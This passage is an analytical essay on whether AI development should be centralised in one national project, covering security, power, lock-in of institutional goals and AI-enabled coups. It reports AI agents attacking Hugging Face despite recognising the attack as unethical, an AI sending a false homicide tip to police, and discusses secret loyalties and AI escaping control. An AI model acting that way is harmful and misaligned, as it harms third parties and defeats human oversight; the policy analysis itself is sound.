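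The case for merging is stronger on security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, and a single project would have fewer systems to defend and closer access to government security experts. But it would also be a more tempting target, and some weak points depend on the number of staff and buildings rather than the number of projects. Forethought guesses that merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than China, which is among the most capable and would have even more reason to try to steal the weights.

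Its main objection concerns power. Rival companies employ people who can detect wrongdoing in another laboratory and have a motive to expose it. The companies also compete to sell their best models, which spreads the benefits. A single project would lack these pressures and would probably work more closely with the government, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies.

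A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and its charter could forbid political lobbying. However, a company with rivals has to sell access to survive, while a single project would do so only by policy and could stop once it was strong enough. If the project became more powerful than the government, the government might also be unable to replace its leaders, even if they made serious errors.

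Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but says that this is very uncertain and that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### When one project would be safer

That conclusion could be wrong for several reasons. The government might be able to protect one project against foreign spies but not five. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, since nobody has much experience regulating catastrophic risks from AI. China might also lack the computing power to respond.

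Whether a single national AI project is a good idea depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought estimates a less than 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept a good deal of concentrated power for a modest gain in safety.

Some supporters of a single project also argue that more projects mean more chances to fail. Suppose each project that builds AGI has a 10% chance of losing control of it. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would then be safer even if the lack of outside scrutiny tripled its risk to 30%. But the five would not really be independent, because AI companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If they would all fail or all succeed together, the risk with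 five projects would also be 10%, and this argument would not favour a single project.

A merger might also slow AI development. Forethought counts this as a drawback in the race with China, but people who think AI is advancing too quickly may count it as an advantage.

Two compromises would centralise only some decision rights. A central project could train the most capable models and test their safety, then share slightly less capable models with private companies to sell. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second compromise resembles Sah and Stiglitz's rule that two reviewers must both agree, which suits decisions where a mistaken approval would do great harm.

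Several governments could also share one project. Forethought has discussed a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. That could stop one country from controlling the project, but it would not create a competing project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. The coalition's voting rules would then matter far more than Intelsat's.

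### Government moves in 2025 and 2026

American officials have been quicker to talk about a single national AI project than to organise one. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

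The White House has also linked its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. Tooze finds the comparison unhelpful in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, partly because the main figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to Genesis. That is less than 2% of what Meta alone may spend on capital projects in 2026.

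The government's other moves leave the companies separate. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent committee, which will oversee their internal controls, to meet by 31 January 2027.

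In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require laboratories to disclose security breaches and hacking incidents (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). When Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the force declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, 2026).

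These moves mostly give the government more information. Officials should hear about incidents sooner, but the companies still decide what to build, and their promises under the accord do not let the government replace their leaders. Sam Altman's idea of giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI would share profits without transferring control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) goes much further, arguing that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology.

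People who expect a single project usually point to the rising cost of training models, the government's security interests, or the chance that one company will pull far ahead. Forethought replies that rising costs would reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one, that governments can work with several contractors, and that rules could make the leader sell access to its models cheaply. So far, events in the United States fit that reply. A crisis could change this quickly, and officials would probably use whatever plan was already available. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore recommends drafting one in advance that includes outside audits, a board drawn from several groups, and powers that expire.

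### A chief executive in every post

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has described how AI could centralise a company far more than any founder has managed. In an essay on AI firms, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people focus too much on how clever one model will be and overlook that AIs can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". He imagines a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. A human chief executive can attend only a few meetings a day, but this firm could copy its chief executive's judgement into every role.

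That would remove part of Hayek's objection to central direction, because the "man on the spot" would be a copy of the chief executive. The copy could act on what it saw in a warehouse without first turning it into a report.

It could also remove the managers' reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example from Alonso and colleagues' model, the managers were biased, and the expected loss was between 0.44 and 0.45 whoever made the decisions. Copies that cared equally about both divisions (λ = ½) could tell each other the truth, and the loss would fall to 0.400, the lowest the model allows.

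Some of Hayek's argument still holds. Two copies of a model start with the same weights but then receive different information, and what one copy received in its warehouse this morning isn't available to another until somebody passes it on. Kim and colleagues' experiments showed how much information agents can lose when they compress it into messages. The firm also needs market prices to learn what outsiders want and what its supplies are worth to others.

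People in different posts bring different judgement as well as different facts. If a warehouse manager and the chief executive read the same sales figures, one may see a trend where the other sees the effect of a holiday. Two copies of the same model will usually see the same thing. A firm run by such copies would have few ways to learn that their judgement was bad, even if each copy had different information.

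A mistake matters less at one firm among many than in a single national project, because a competitor could exploit the firm's mistake and take its customers.

### How an institution could keep its goals

A human institution's goals change partly because its people do. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could end this. They claim that it would be technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. This would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can change an institution's goals for a very long time. They do not argue that it will happen.

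The first step is to store the institution's goals as digital files, which can be copied exactly and kept in many places. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies from intact ones once a year. The chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, the chance is about one in ten thousand.

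Storing an institution's founding text is easy, but later readers may disagree about what it means. Countries have kept their constitutions for centuries and still argue about them. An AI institution could also store the model that originally interpreted the text, and run a fresh copy of it to answer new questions as they came up.

It also has to stop its working agents from drifting from the goals as they learn. It could test them regularly against the stored original, have several AIs review important decisions, and reset any agent that had changed too much. Unlike human institutions, it would not have to find new leaders because of old age and death.

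The institution would still need to spread its sites far apart, because a natural disaster could otherwise destroy them all at once. A stronger rival could also defeat it, so the argument for extreme stability is strongest for an institution with no serious rivals, perhaps a world government. The scheme also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If they fail, the same methods could preserve the wrong goals equally well.

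### What a permanent controller gains and loses

Such a controller would avoid the succession problem. If an institution changes leaders four times in a century and each handover has a 0.3 chance of destroying it, its probability of surviving all four is 0.7⁴ = 0.24. But an institution that never changes its controller would also lose the correction that a new leader can bring.

To compare the two effects, suppose also that the first leader's plan has a one-in-five chance of containing a serious flaw. The first leader never notices it, but each successor has an even chance of correcting it. After four successors, a flaw in the original plan has a one-in-16 chance of remaining.

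| Situation after a century | One permanent controller | Four handovers |
|---|---|---|
| The institution survives with a sound plan | 80% | 23.7% |
| The institution survives with the flaw | 20% | 0.3% |
| The institution has ended | 0% | 76% |

The permanent controller does far better if the only aim is for a sound institution to survive, but its risk of a lasting flaw is more than 60 times higher. If a sound institution is valued at +1 and one that has ended at 0, the permanent controller has the better expected result unless a flawed institution is valued below about −2.9.

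That seems unlikely for an ordinary company, because customers can leave. But a flawed world government could easily be that bad, since nobody could leave and nothing could replace it. An institution's end can also do some good. For example, after star scientists died, outsiders published more in their fields.

The example favours handovers by leaving out the flaws that real successors introduce. But it also assumes that nothing can destroy or corrupt the permanent controller, which is much harder to believe.

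### What copying does not protect

Copying the model protects an institution against losing its leader, a protection that no company with a human founder has. A fire at one data centre would do little harm if other copies could carry on the same day.

It offers little protection against errors that all the copies share. A faulty update could change every copy overnight, and so could an intruder or a senior employee who gained control of the updates. At xAI, one bad update made Grok praise Hitler. Suppose the controller has a 1% chance each year of being corrupted and not repaired. Its chance of lasting a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 1.4% a year it falls to 24%, the same as for the institution with four risky handovers.

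Engineers can reduce this risk by giving an update to a few copies first, watching what happens and keeping old versions for comparison. But comparing an agent with the stored original catches only what has changed since. If the original had a flaw, every faithful copy would pass and an agent that had corrected it would fail. The orchestrator that misread "2025" as "2024" missed its own mistake for the same reason.

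The stored original would also be the best target for anyone who wanted to capture the institution. Whoever replaced it could use the ordinary checks for drift to reset all the honest copies to match the replacement.

Outside checks, such as a model with different errors or a group of people who could change the goals, would help more. But each makes the institution less stable, because anyone who can correct a bad goal can also abandon a good one. A founder who wants permanent goals therefore has to be confident they are right before anyone has seen their effects.

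### When nobody can refuse

Human staff provide another check, because even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If military and government leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to themselves, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

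In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse. Officials can also delay carrying out orders they think are unlawful, and large bureaucracies are slow anyway, so one person has trouble imposing their will on a whole country. Employees can resist company leaders too. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and got the board's decision to fire Sam Altman reversed, but this also weakened the board that was supposed to oversee him.

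Replacing people with copies of one AI model could make it less likely that an illegal order is refused. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If ten copies of one model replace them, and the copies always decide alike and have the same 20% chance of refusing, the chance falls to 20%.

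The same uniformity could make refusal far more reliable. If developers trained the model to refuse orders to overthrow the constitution, and the training worked, all ten copies would refuse. Training the model to obey its user would not be enough, since the user may be the person staging the coup. Forethought supports research on AI that follows the law as well as its instructions, though somebody would have to decide which laws count and how a model should recognise a violation.

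The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a discouraging precedent, because hundreds joined in even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical.

Forethought also suggests checks that do not depend on the model's own values. The law could require several people to authorise the use of force, and limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command. Governments could keep full logs of what their AI systems do and have other AIs search those logs for suspicious orders. This might make AI staff easier to supervise than people, who rarely write down their reasons. But the logs only help if somebody outside the leader's control reads them and can act on them.

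Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, in which the people who build a model train it to obey them while it appears to serve everyone. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty cannot affect all of those systems. A single national project would leave only one western supplier of the most advanced models, and fewer outsiders with the skill to discover whether its builders had given them a secret loyalty.
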